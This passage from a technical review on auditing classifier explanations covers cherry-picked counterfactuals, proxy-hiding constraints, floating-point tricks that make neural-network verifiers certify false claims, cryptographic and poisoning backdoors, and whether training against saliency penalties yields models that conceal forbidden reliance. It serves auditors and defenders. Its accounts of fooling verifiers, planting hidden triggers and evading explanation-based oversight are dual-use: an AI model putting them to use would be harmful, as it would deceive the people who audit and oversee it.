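Even an auditor with full access may miss manipulation if they check too few people. Hinns and colleagues explained a random forest's decisions on the Adult data by running the DiCE algorithm with ten seeds for each person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who repeated the procedure could see that it sometimes hadn't. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor would find no discrepancy among the first ten people, but among the first 100, the reported explanation changed more features than necessary in eight cases. A random sample of ten of these 100 people would miss all eight cases about 42% of the time, and a sample of 30 would miss them about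 5% of the time.

An auditor with partial access might try to detect cherry-picking by looking for unusually poor explanations. Hinns and colleagues tested this by comparing DiCE runs that could change any feature with runs that could change only non-sensitive ones. They compared 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, each covering the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run did better, changing fewer features on average. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so a narrower search can happen to find a shorter answer. Quality scores are therefore poor evidence of cherry-picking.

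An auditor who sees only the explanations can rarely detect a problem. One exception is when the explanations contradict what the provider has said about its model. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model of income and gender, explanations showing that a higher income helps women and hurts men would contradict that claim.

These experiments concern counterfactuals, so applying their lesson to abductive explanations is an inference. Goethals and colleagues expect their similar discussion of counterfactuals to apply to other post-hoc methods, but neither paper tests abductive explanations. With either kind of explanation, the provider can see several valid answers before choosing one. But much of the difficulty in the counterfactual experiments comes from random search, while the deletion algorithm always returns the same explanation for a given model, domain and feature order.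 An auditor who has the model, domain and feature order can check the result exactly.

Abductive explanations also give the provider less freedom. In another example by Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't tell her that being male would also have been enough. If the domain included men, every abductive explanation of her refusal would mention gender. The figures of 8 in 100 and 25 in 100 therefore don't indicate how often abductive explanations could hide a protected feature.

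### Choosing the domain

The lender can also influence an explanation through the domain. In the previous section, a limit of one changed feature was enough to reveal that gender alone decides an outcome. That limit fails for the majority vote. No single change reverses the refusal at (1, 1, 1), so the guarantee holds without fixing any feature and the explanation is empty. With a limit of two changes, all three explanations reappear. An auditor who suspects that several proxies can replace one another must allow several features to change together.

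Background constraints, which exclude impossible combinations of values, are harder to judge because there are good reasons to use them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) calls the assumption that every combination is possible "usually unsupportable", and finds that constraints make abductive explanations substantially shorter and faster to compute. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a company that shortlists computer science graduates by the courses they took. The explanation for one graduate is that she took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. The university requires probability for the artificial intelligence course, so adding this rule as a constraint makes "probability" redundant and removes it from the explanation.

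A true constraint can remove race from an explanation in the same way. Suppose a lender refuses every minority applicant and nobody else, so $f=r$. Over all combinations of values, the only explanation for a refusal is {$r$}. Now suppose all minority applicants live in the district, no other applicants do, and the lender adds the constraint $p_1=r$. Then {$p_1$} is also a correct explanation, because every district resident in the domain belongs to the minority. The lemma no longer forces race into the explanation, because the constraint excludes the otherwise identical person of another race. The model uses only race, but the lender can prove that living in the district is sufficient for refusal. A surrogate can similarly replace a prohibited feature with a permitted one that matches it.

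Gorji and Rubin treat two explanations as equivalent if they apply to the same possible people, and they "pick an arbitrary representative" from each group of equivalent explanations. This is reasonable if one only wants to know whom the explanation covers, but {$r$} and {$p_1$} mean very different things to an auditor, and a lender choosing between them would clearly prefer one.

The lender can get the same result without stating a constraint. Cooper and Amgoud describe explanations computed from a sample, such as a dataset, instead of the whole feature space. The guarantee covers only the people in the sample. If the lender's sample includes no white residents of the district, {$p_1$} is a correct explanation of the refusal within that sample, even if many white people live there.

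An auditor can test a constraint against independent records, where one white resident of the district would disprove $p_1=r$. The auditor can also remove the constraint, change only the race entry and run the model again. For the lender with $f=r$, this reverses the decision.

### Explanations that list almost everything

A correct explanation can also be too long to be informative. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that if changing any one feature would alter the prediction, the only abductive explanation is the entire input. A rejected applicant might then receive a list of all 20 entries on her form, including gender, and be unable to tell whether gender had mattered more than her telephone number.

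The number of explanations can be a problem even when each one is fairly short. Suppose a lender looks for 20 warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least ten of them. For an applicant with all 20, any ten signs are enough to guarantee refusal but nine are not, so there are 184,756 explanations, and each sign appears in exactly half of them.

Constraints can shorten explanations. In an extreme case described by Gorji and Rubin, one feature implies all the others, so an explanation that listed every feature shrinks to that one. But the auditor should check which features a constraint removes, as the district example shows. If the auditor only wants to know about gender, testing whether gender is necessary or relevant is better than reading the list.

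### Using background knowledge to find proxies

The lender could replace race with the district because the two are linked, and the same link can reveal the replacement. If every district resident belongs to the minority, an explanation that mentions only the district applies only to members of the minority. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) builds a method on this idea.

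One example used a single-layer neural network trained to identify good credit risks from the German Credit data, simplified to ten yes-or-no features. The data included no car loan applications from single women, so the example used the constraint that anyone single who applies for a car loan is a man. The network rated a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation listed his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single). It didn't mention gender, but under the constraint it could apply only to men.

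Sonna and Grastien call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but every real person it applies to has the same value of that feature. They count a model as biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either contains the protected feature or is a factor of proxy discrimination.

This resolves the majority example if everyone who lives in the district and attended the school belongs to the minority. Two of the three explanations contain $r$, and the third, {$p_1$, $p_2$}, then applies only to minority applicants. The refusal passed Darwiche and Hirth's test for an unbiased decision, but under the new definition it is enough to make the model biased. Yahya's case is less conclusive, because Sonna and Grastien show only one of his explanations and others might have neither problem.

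The method requires the constraint to hold without exception. Single women do apply for car loans, even if none of the 1,000 borrowers in this dataset did. In their appendix, Sonna and Grastien explain the decision on a hypothetical applicant called Hawa, a single woman with a car loan. If the constraint allowed for people like her, Yahya's explanation would no longer apply only to men. Proxies that are 90% accurate also satisfy no exact rule, so the method wouldn't flag {$p_1$, $p_2$}, even though the lender refuses 99% of one group and 1% of the other. A statistical version would work better. If the two groups are equally large, about 99% of the people with both proxies belong to the minority, and an auditor could flag any explanation where one group's share exceeds a threshold such as 95%.

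The result also depends on who supplies the background knowledge. Sonna and Grastien prove that if the constraints don't mention the protected feature, no feature can qualify as a proxy for it. A lender could therefore supply accurate constraints about age, income and employment, omit any about race, and pass the test.

Ignoring background knowledge can also give misleading results. Another of their theorems concerns an unbiased model whose decision is reversed for one impossible person, who differs from a real person only in the protected feature. The changed model is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's criterion, although it treats every real person as before. The criterion can also miss discrimination. If $p_1=r$ for all real applicants, a lender that refuses everyone in the district refuses the whole minority and no one else. Race appears in none of the explanations for its decisions, so the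 lender counts as unbiased by the criterion.

Evidence of a proxy isn't enough to determine whether the treatment is unfair. Sonna and Grastien conclude that the network treated Yahya fairly, because it also gives a good rating to women who are not single and have the same age, savings and loan length. This conclusion assumes a mapping that specifies which female profile corresponds to his. A lender that supplied the mapping could choose a favourable comparison, so the auditor needs to control the mapping as well as the constraints. The paper illustrates the method on individual cases and doesn't test it on a large scale.

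### Fixing the rules in advance

Since checks on finished explanations are unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. Providers should disclose their complete settings, including random seeds and the amount of computation. Regulators should agree on standard methods and ranking rules for each industry, and methods that involve randomness should use seeds declared in advance. Repeating a declared procedure can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried no other procedures first. The provider must therefore fix its choices before it sees any explanations, for example with a cryptographic commitment.

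For abductive explanations, the parties should settle the algorithm, the domain with its constraints, and the order in which the algorithm tests the features. The order determines what an auditor can learn:

- If the algorithm tests protected features first, the result omits all of them exactly when the other features are sufficient without them. This is Darwiche and Hirth's test for an unbiased decision. For the majority vote, it returns {$p_1$, $p_2$}.
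- If the algorithm tests protected features last, they are more likely to remain. For the majority vote, it returns {$r$, $p_1$} or {$r$, $p_2$}, either of which proves that the classifier is biased.

Running both orders takes little compute, but the second order can still miss a relevant feature. For example, if the explanations of a decision are {$a$, $r$} and {$b$}, testing $a$, then $b$, then $r$ returns {$b$}, which omits $r$.

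If the lender reported every explanation, it could not choose which ones to show, and this may be practical for a small model. For a decision with 184,756 explanations, the lender could instead report whether each protected feature appears in all, some or none of them. The auditor would still need to search the whole classifier, because race can be absent from every explanation of one refusal and decisive in another.

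A fixed order prevents the lender from choosing among explanations, but a builder who knows the order could train several models and submit the one that looks best under it. The auditor could prevent this by drawing the order at random after receiving the model. For the refusal at (1, 1, 1), the algorithm omits race only if it tests race before both proxies, so a random order would reveal race two times out of three.

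## When the proof does not cover the deployed system

An auditor who checks an abductive explanation works with a mathematical description of the model, whereas a loan applicant gets her decision from a running system. The system may round numbers in ways that the description leaves out, or the lender may have replaced the model since the audit. Even if neither problem arises, the check may take too long to be practical.

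### Arithmetic that depends on the machine

Proofs about neural networks usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Single precision, the usual default in machine-learning software, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) but not the next whole number, so adding 1 leaves it unchanged. Therefore

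$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{in single precision}\\ 1 & \text{in double precision}\end{cases}$$

The order of the steps also affects the result. A single-precision computer that subtracts $2^{24}$ before adding 1 gets 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

These differences rarely matter in an ordinary network, but a builder can make them decide an outcome. As a hypothetical example, suppose the lender adds this term to its score, with $m=1$ for men and $m=0$ for women:

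$$0.3\,m\,\bigl[1-\bigl((2^{24}+1)-2^{24}\bigr)\bigr]$$

The bracket is zero in real arithmetic, so gender has no effect, but it is 1 in single precision, which gives every man an extra 0.3. The refused woman scores 0.38, while an otherwise identical man scores 0.68 and gets the loan. A solver that uses real arithmetic could correctly prove an explanation of her refusal that omits gender. The lemma about necessary features still holds, but only for the function in the proof, which gives both applicants the same score.

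### Verifiers that certified false claims

Several groups have exploited this gap in robustness verifiers. These verifiers try to prove that an input has no adversarial examples within a set distance, and they can replace the solver in the deletion algorithm.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, without changing the network's weights. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then looked for a permitted change that would alter the network's answer through rounding error. They used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, and ran the networks on five implementations that organise the same sums differently. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the photographs, it succeeded for between 6 and 25 of the 32 images, depending on the implementation,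 and most often with a fast algorithm that has larger rounding errors. MIPVerify failed because it doesn't model the network's rounding, and the solver it relies on also rounds.

This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but, because its bounds leave a safety margin, none of the darkened ones. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, that margin was too small, and CROWN certified a network whose answer they could change on all five implementations. To save time, verifiers such as CROWN merge some of a network's layers, so they don't calculate the same sums as the network.

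The errors can also be large. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a digit classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the output when a trigger appears in the input. Brightening one corner pixel slightly made the network report the next digit up. This change was well within the permitted distance, so every test image had a nearby version that the network got wrong. MIPVerify reported such versions for only 4.38% of images, the same share as for the network without the backdoor. The solver had added some numbers in a different order from the network, and rounding had erased the small number that would have revealed the backdoor.

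Szász and colleagues presented a related attack at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes it as a backdoor triggered by features of the execution environment, such as numerical precision or the order in which numbers are added. Such a network can behave well on the auditor's computer and badly on the lender's.

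Careful rounding inside the verifier does not necessarily prevent this. Some verifiers use interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower limit of each result down and the upper limit up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. Project slides from Continental (2026), the car-parts company, show how this can fail when a double-precision computer adds $2^{53}$, 1 and 1:

| Order of addition | Computer's result | Interval |
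|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53}+1)+1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$ |
| $(1+1)+2^{53}$ | $2^{53}+2$ | exactly $2^{53}+2$ |

The exact sum is $2^{53}+2$, and both intervals contain it. But a verifier that adds in the second order will rule out $2^{53}$, the result a computer gets by adding in the first. The verifier is sound in theory, because its interval contains the exact sum, but not in practice, because the interval may exclude what the deployed system computes.

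Murray tested a certifier that its developers had formally verified. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic contains no rounding. It works out how fast the network's outputs can change and certifies an image if the predicted class leads by a wide enough margin. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the standard distances. He then altered the weights to magnify the networks' rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images for this altered classifier, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For two other altered networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

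Rounding is therefore a small problem unless the builder wants to deceive the verifier, in which case it is serious. An auditor who checks explanations because the lender has a motive to mislead should treat rounding as a serious problem.

### What false certificates do to explanations

None of these studies tested explanations, but if the verifier wrongly reports that there is no counterexample, the deletion algorithm frees a feature that should have stayed fixed. The resulting set of features may not be sufficient for the deployed network, and the omitted feature could be gender.

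VeriX, the system by Wu and colleagues, uses the Marabou verifier. Murray lists Marabou, α,β-CROWN and several others among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Explanations built on these tools therefore describe an idealised network. For an honestly trained network, they will probably be right about the deployed one too, because a single pixel usually shifts the output by far more than a rounding error, so the guarantee should rarely come within a rounding error of failing. However, the deletion algorithm frees as many pixels as it can, which moves the guarantee closer to the point where it fails, and Jia and Rinard found their false certificates near that point.

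The effect of rounding also depends on the type of model. A single decision tree only compares features with thresholds, so rounding has few chances to change its decisions. Boosted trees are more exposed because they add up many outputs. Fast explanation algorithms for monotonic classifiers rely on monotonicity, which rounding can destroy. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used in neural networks that never decreases in real arithmetic. In single precision, its value at 15 is 0.9375, but at a number about 0.000003 larger it drops to 0.93749994. A drop this small would rarely change a loan decision unless a builder had designed later layers to magnify it.

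An auditor can still expose the extra 0.3 for men by resubmitting an application with the gender changed, but only if the auditor queries the system that makes the real decisions. A copy on the auditor's own computer might use double precision and treat the two applicants equally.

### Verifying what the computer calculates

Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect the digit classifier's accuracy, but it disturbed the exact cancellation the backdoor depended on. About half of such changes disable the backdoor permanently. In one case where it survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An auditor could approve only the altered network, so that the approval would be valid whether or not the backdoor survived. Zombori and colleagues designed this defence against their own attack and expect that other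 numerical attacks are possible.

Murray's solution is to include the network's rounding in the proof. The original certifier approves an image if the leading class is ahead of each rival by a margin $m$ that satisfies $m>L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance and $L$ limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The new one requires

$$m>L\varepsilon+E$$

where $E$ limits the total effect of rounding, both on the original image and on every permitted variation of it. It takes a few milliseconds per image and rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

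The number of certificates lost depends on the task. The share of digits with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but the share of CIFAR-10 photographs with one fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the network's rounding errors in double precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some specialised chips use, the method certified nothing. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates has not been formally verified. The method applies to fully connected networks and to small changes in all inputs at once, so it would need adapting before an auditor could use it to compute abductive explanations.

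A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Most of the tools had improved markedly after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, and the new version joined the field's annual competition in 2026. The tools are still far from able to support an explanation of a large network.

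Other groups are working on the verifiers themselves. The Continental slides, from February 2026, announce two new verifiers that account for the order of addition. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* also describes a significant gap between theoretical soundness and practical implementation, and proposes closing it with constraint programming.

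The lender could also give up floating-point arithmetic. A fixed-point network stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as ten-thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order as long as the totals stay within the computer's range, so two computers that follow the same rounding rule after each multiplication will get the same output. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, describes every bit of such a network's calculations in a form that standard optimisation solvers accept. The proof then covers the right function, although a solver that uses floating point internally could still make a mistake. For a small loan model, fixed-point arithmetic seems the most practical choice, as long as the lender also uses the fixed-point version to make its decisions.

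### Proving which model made the decision

A proof about one model does not help an applicant if the lender uses another. A lender could submit a fair model for audit and decide applications with a different one, or switch models for particular applicants. It can justify never showing the model because the weights are a trade secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with two cryptographic tools.

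The first is a commitment, a short string that the lender calculates from the model's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender (the prover) convince the applicant (the checker) that a statement about the secret weights is true without revealing anything else about them. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the checker, and sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of doing so. Soundness has a different meaning for a verifier, which is sound if the properties it declares true hold for the network.

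ExpProof combines the two tools as follows:

1. The lender commits to the weights. The network's architecture is public, and the lender either publishes the explanation settings or commits to them too.
2. The applicant submits her data and a random number.
3. The lender returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated both from the committed weights.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

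The random number stops the lender from rerunning LIME until gender gets a low score, a trick described earlier. The lender commits to its own random number in advance, and the two numbers together determine which altered copies LIME uses, so neither side can choose the copies alone.

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, so ExpProof avoids repeating LIME's whole calculation inside the proof. LIME fits its linear model by finding the coefficients $w$ that minimise a loss $\ell(w)$. It is easier to check that a proposed answer is good than to find it. The lender supplies some auxiliary numbers $u$, from which anyone can calculate a lower limit $g(u)$ on the smallest possible loss. If $w^*$ is the best solution, then

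$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\le \ell(w)-g(u)$$

A small right-hand side therefore proves that the lender's coefficients are nearly optimal.

For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds to check. A lender that refused 10,000 people a day would need ten or eleven such servers running constantly, which a bank could afford. However, the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and each explanation used 300 altered copies. A larger network would need more computation for each copy. A variant that first searches for the nearest input with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes per proof.

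The proof software can't handle floating-point numbers, so Yadav and colleagues converted the weights to fixed point with four decimal places. This reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. If the lender makes its decisions with the same fixed-point network and a solver analyses that network, the conversion also removes the mismatch between the arithmetic the solver analyses and the arithmetic the lender uses.

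### A correct run of LIME on a dishonest model

ExpProof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME explains that model accurately. A lender could commit to a single network that imitates a scaffolded classifier, run LIME on it honestly and prove every step. The explanation would still attribute the decision to the innocuous feature, and the applicant would receive a valid proof with it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a lender from training a model to give harmless explanations.

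They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that a stated procedure produced the weights. If the auditor could see the procedure, the proof would expose, for example, a penalty on the gradient with respect to gender. It would not by itself show that the procedure was fair or that the training data had not been manipulated.

The lender could instead use the same tools to prove an abductive explanation. Part of this would be easy, because the lender would need to show only one counterexample for each feature in the explanation, which takes at most two runs of the model. Proving that the listed features are sufficient is much harder, because the lender must show that no counterexample exists anywhere in the domain, and for a neural network the record of that search can be enormously long. To test whether gender is necessary, the lender would prove the committed model's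 output on the applicant's data and on the same data with the gender changed. That is far less work than proving the 300 outputs in an ExpProof explanation, and it would give the applicant a check that she currently can't perform, though it would not reveal discrimination through proxies.

Commitments are therefore useful for verified explanations even without a proof of the explanation itself. An auditor could examine the committed model once, under confidentiality, and each applicant could later check that the same model was used to decide her case. As long as everyone sees the same commitment, the company could not give auditors different answers than it gives customers.

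### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even if the auditor has the right model and the right arithmetic, a builder may be able to hide something in the weights that no practical test can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a service that slightly alters their details, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves them. The bank can't find the backdoor by testing accuracy, because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

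They prove two main results, with different guarantees. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trigger acts like a signature hidden in the input. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even if it can read the altered classifier's weights. A person who read the weights might still notice that the classifier checks signatures. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also relies on this assumption.

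In the second result, the backdoor is also hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The result applies to training methods that choose a network's first layer at random and adjust only the last layer. The builder replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random, and otherwise follows the method exactly. To detect the replacement, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one type of network, this is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, it is sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data. Most networks are trained much further after their random start, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training.

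The second result also limits what efficient verifiers can do. Suppose a sound verifier runs in polynomial time and certifies honestly trained networks of this kind as robust with probability $p$. It can never certify a backdoored one, because every input to that network has a nearby version that gets a different answer. The verifier would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network with an advantage of $p$. The theorem rules out any efficient test with more than a negligible advantage, so $p$ must be negligible. Such a verifier therefore fails on nearly all the honest networks too, so its failure to certify a network is no evidence of a backdoor.

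### What exact verification can still find

The theorems exclude only efficient detectors. A complete verifier may take exponential time, but with enough time it would find an input that activates the backdoor. A backdoor therefore can't make a sound and complete verifier issue a false proof, provided the verifier models the deployed arithmetic correctly. But it can make the verifier run until the auditor gives up. An auditor who treats a timeout as a pass would then be deceived. If the auditor instead keeps every unsettled feature in the explanation, the explanation would be long but valid.

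Hiding behavior is harder in small models. A classifier with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, so an auditor can try them all. Cryptographic backdoors need far more possible inputs, though a few numerical fields with many digits could provide them.

An auditor should look at the counterexamples as well as the list of features. Suppose a trigger in the last digits of the requested amount can reverse a refusal. By the lemma, every abductive explanation must then include the amount. That looks unremarkable, since honest lenders also consider the amount. A counterexample would be much more revealing if it showed that a request for €10,000 is refused but one for €10,000.37 is approved.

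A lender could use such a backdoor to discriminate by adding the trigger to men's files before the model reads them. This resembles the attack by Slack and colleagues on counterfactual explanations, in which a small perturbation gives the favoured group easier terms. When the lender refused a woman a loan, the explanation might omit gender. But if the lender added the trigger often, approval rates would differ between men and women with similar finances, and an auditor with the lender's real decisions could measure the difference without finding the trigger.

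Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A proof of training would work only if it also covered the random numbers used, which the client could supply, for example. Further training by the client may have no effect, because a builder can convert any network into an equivalent one that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of the input removes the effect of small triggers, but the noise has to be larger than the trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. A builder who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

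*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the worst case requires considerable control over training. An attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of some training examples can't install a trigger rule that defenders can't work out, because the training process has to learn the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the attacker's. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, both attacker and defender succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

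The result assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which may be hard to get. It also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the weights or the random numbers. It is therefore reassuring about outsiders who contribute training data, but not about a lender that trains its own model.

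## Whether training alone would teach a model to evade explanations

In most of the attacks described so far, somebody wanted the explanation to mislead. But a lender with honest intentions could get the same result if its training process rewards clean explanations. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Explanations affect what training rewards, or which finished models the developer keeps.
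2. Some models pass the test on explanations without dropping the forbidden behaviour.
3. Training reaches these evasive models more easily than honest ones.
4. The overseer does not notice.

The deliberate attacks support only the claim that evasive models exist. Heo and colleagues produced networks with false saliency maps by writing the false map into the training objective, which an honest developer would not do. Only experiments in which nobody is trying to deceive can show whether ordinary training also produces such networks.

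### How explanations affect training

The most direct route is a penalty in the training loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark the features that should not matter and penalised the network for having large gradients there. Their extra term is

$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

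where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if somebody marked feature $d$ of training example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They also proposed a method for cases where nobody has marked anything. It trains one network, penalises the features with the largest gradients, trains another, and repeats. An expert then looks at the explanations of all the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons.

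Many overseers, however, see explanations only after training has finished. If they accept or reject a single model, the explanations have no influence on training. If the developer may try again, the explanations have a small influence. Suppose one in every 1,000 ordinary models hides its use of gender. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the cleanest explanations would have about a 1% chance of finding such a model. A penalty in the loss has a far stronger influence because it affects every training step.

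### Why accuracy could favour an evasive model

A developer usually wants the most accurate model that passes the test. Suppose a lender trains on past decisions that discriminated against women. A model that uses gender reproduces 95% of those decisions, one that uses part-time work as a proxy reproduces 92%, and one that uses neither reproduces 88%. If the test excludes only the model that uses gender, training will favour the proxy model over the one that uses neither, even though nobody asked for a model that hides its discrimination.

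This reasoning applies only if the forbidden information improves accuracy, and permitted features may predict the outcome just as well without it. The reasoning also assumes that training finds the best model available, but gradient descent makes small adjustments from a starting point, and an honest model may be easier to reach than one that uses gender and conceals it.

### Saliency penalties on simple data

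In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, the networks stopped relying on the forbidden features. Their main dataset, Decoy MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the shade. With a penalty on the gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on ordinary digits. A network that still relied on the shade would have misclassified test images because of it, so the penalty must have removed the reliance as well as its trace in the gradients.

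The training images contain only ten shades, so a network could in principle evade explanation by having an output that is flat around each shade and jumps between them, just as a classifier's output can jump between the two values for gender. Training did not produce such a network.

A second dataset combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers, arranged so that the flower measurements also predicted the answer. An ordinary network was 92% accurate, but only 81% accurate without the flower measurements. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with and without them. These were small networks on artificial problems, and the second dataset had only 100 examples.

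Dimanov and colleagues used nearly the same penalty to hide gender, and their networks remained more accurate than networks trained without information about gender. Two differences might explain the contrast. The shape of a digit identifies it almost perfectly, so a network loses little by ignoring the square, whereas the other features in the Adult data may not fully replace gender. Dimanov and colleagues also took a finished network that already used gender and adjusted it for 100 steps, while Ross and colleagues applied their penalty during the original training. Neither experiment separates these explanations. If the second is right, a developer who tries to remove a forbidden feature by fine-tuning is more likely to hide its use than one who applies the penalty from the beginning.

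The penalty also has a gap that an honest developer could overlook. With two classes, the derivative inside the bracket equals

$$(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of approval and $z$ is the score before its conversion to a probability. At $p=0.5$ this is zero, however strongly the feature affects $z$. A network could therefore keep the penalty low by using gender only for borderline applicants, whose outcomes are the easiest to change. Ross and colleagues report no such case. They chose this form because it gave slightly more stable results than the alternative they tried.

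### Saliency penalties on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested similar penalties on medical images. They began with a synthetic task in which a network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. During training, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, and in the test the two positions were swapped. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model ranks every pair backwards.

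The ordinary network had an AUC of 0, so it relied entirely on the box. Both saliency penalties moved the map away from the box and stopped the network from relying on it, although training was unstable and never reached the best possible performance. So far, these results match those on Decoy MNIST.

The X-ray results were much less clear. One task, detecting an enlarged heart, used images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from the first collection, but in the test 90% came from the second, so a network that had learned to recognise the hospital would do badly. The other task, detecting pneumonia, used the same design, with the direction from which the X-ray was taken in place of the hospital. Human annotations or a simple mask marked the region that should matter.

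The table compares ordinary training, the penalty by Ross and colleagues, and two alternatives. GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked region, using the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff trains the network to have the same internal activations whether or not the pixels outside the region have been shuffled, and doesn't use saliency. Overlap is the number of pixels that are both highlighted and inside the region, divided by the number that are highlighted, inside the region, or both.

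| Task | Training | AUC | Overlap of saliency map with region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Enlarged heart | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia | Ross penalty | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |

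GradMask's result for enlarged hearts comes closest to unintended gaming. The maps improved considerably, but the AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74. An ordinary network reached 0.93 when neither hospital had more sick patients than the other. The penalty therefore recovered about a sixth of the lost performance. An overseer who looked only at the maps would have overestimated the improvement.

The new maps may still be accurate. Viviano and colleagues point out that their methods can't remove misleading information inside the marked region. Two hospitals' images might differ in contrast or sharpness everywhere, including over the heart. A network could then use permitted pixels as a proxy for the hospital. If the overseer wanted to stop the model from relying on the hospital, this would meet the definition of gaming, because the penalty would have improved the map without ending that reliance.

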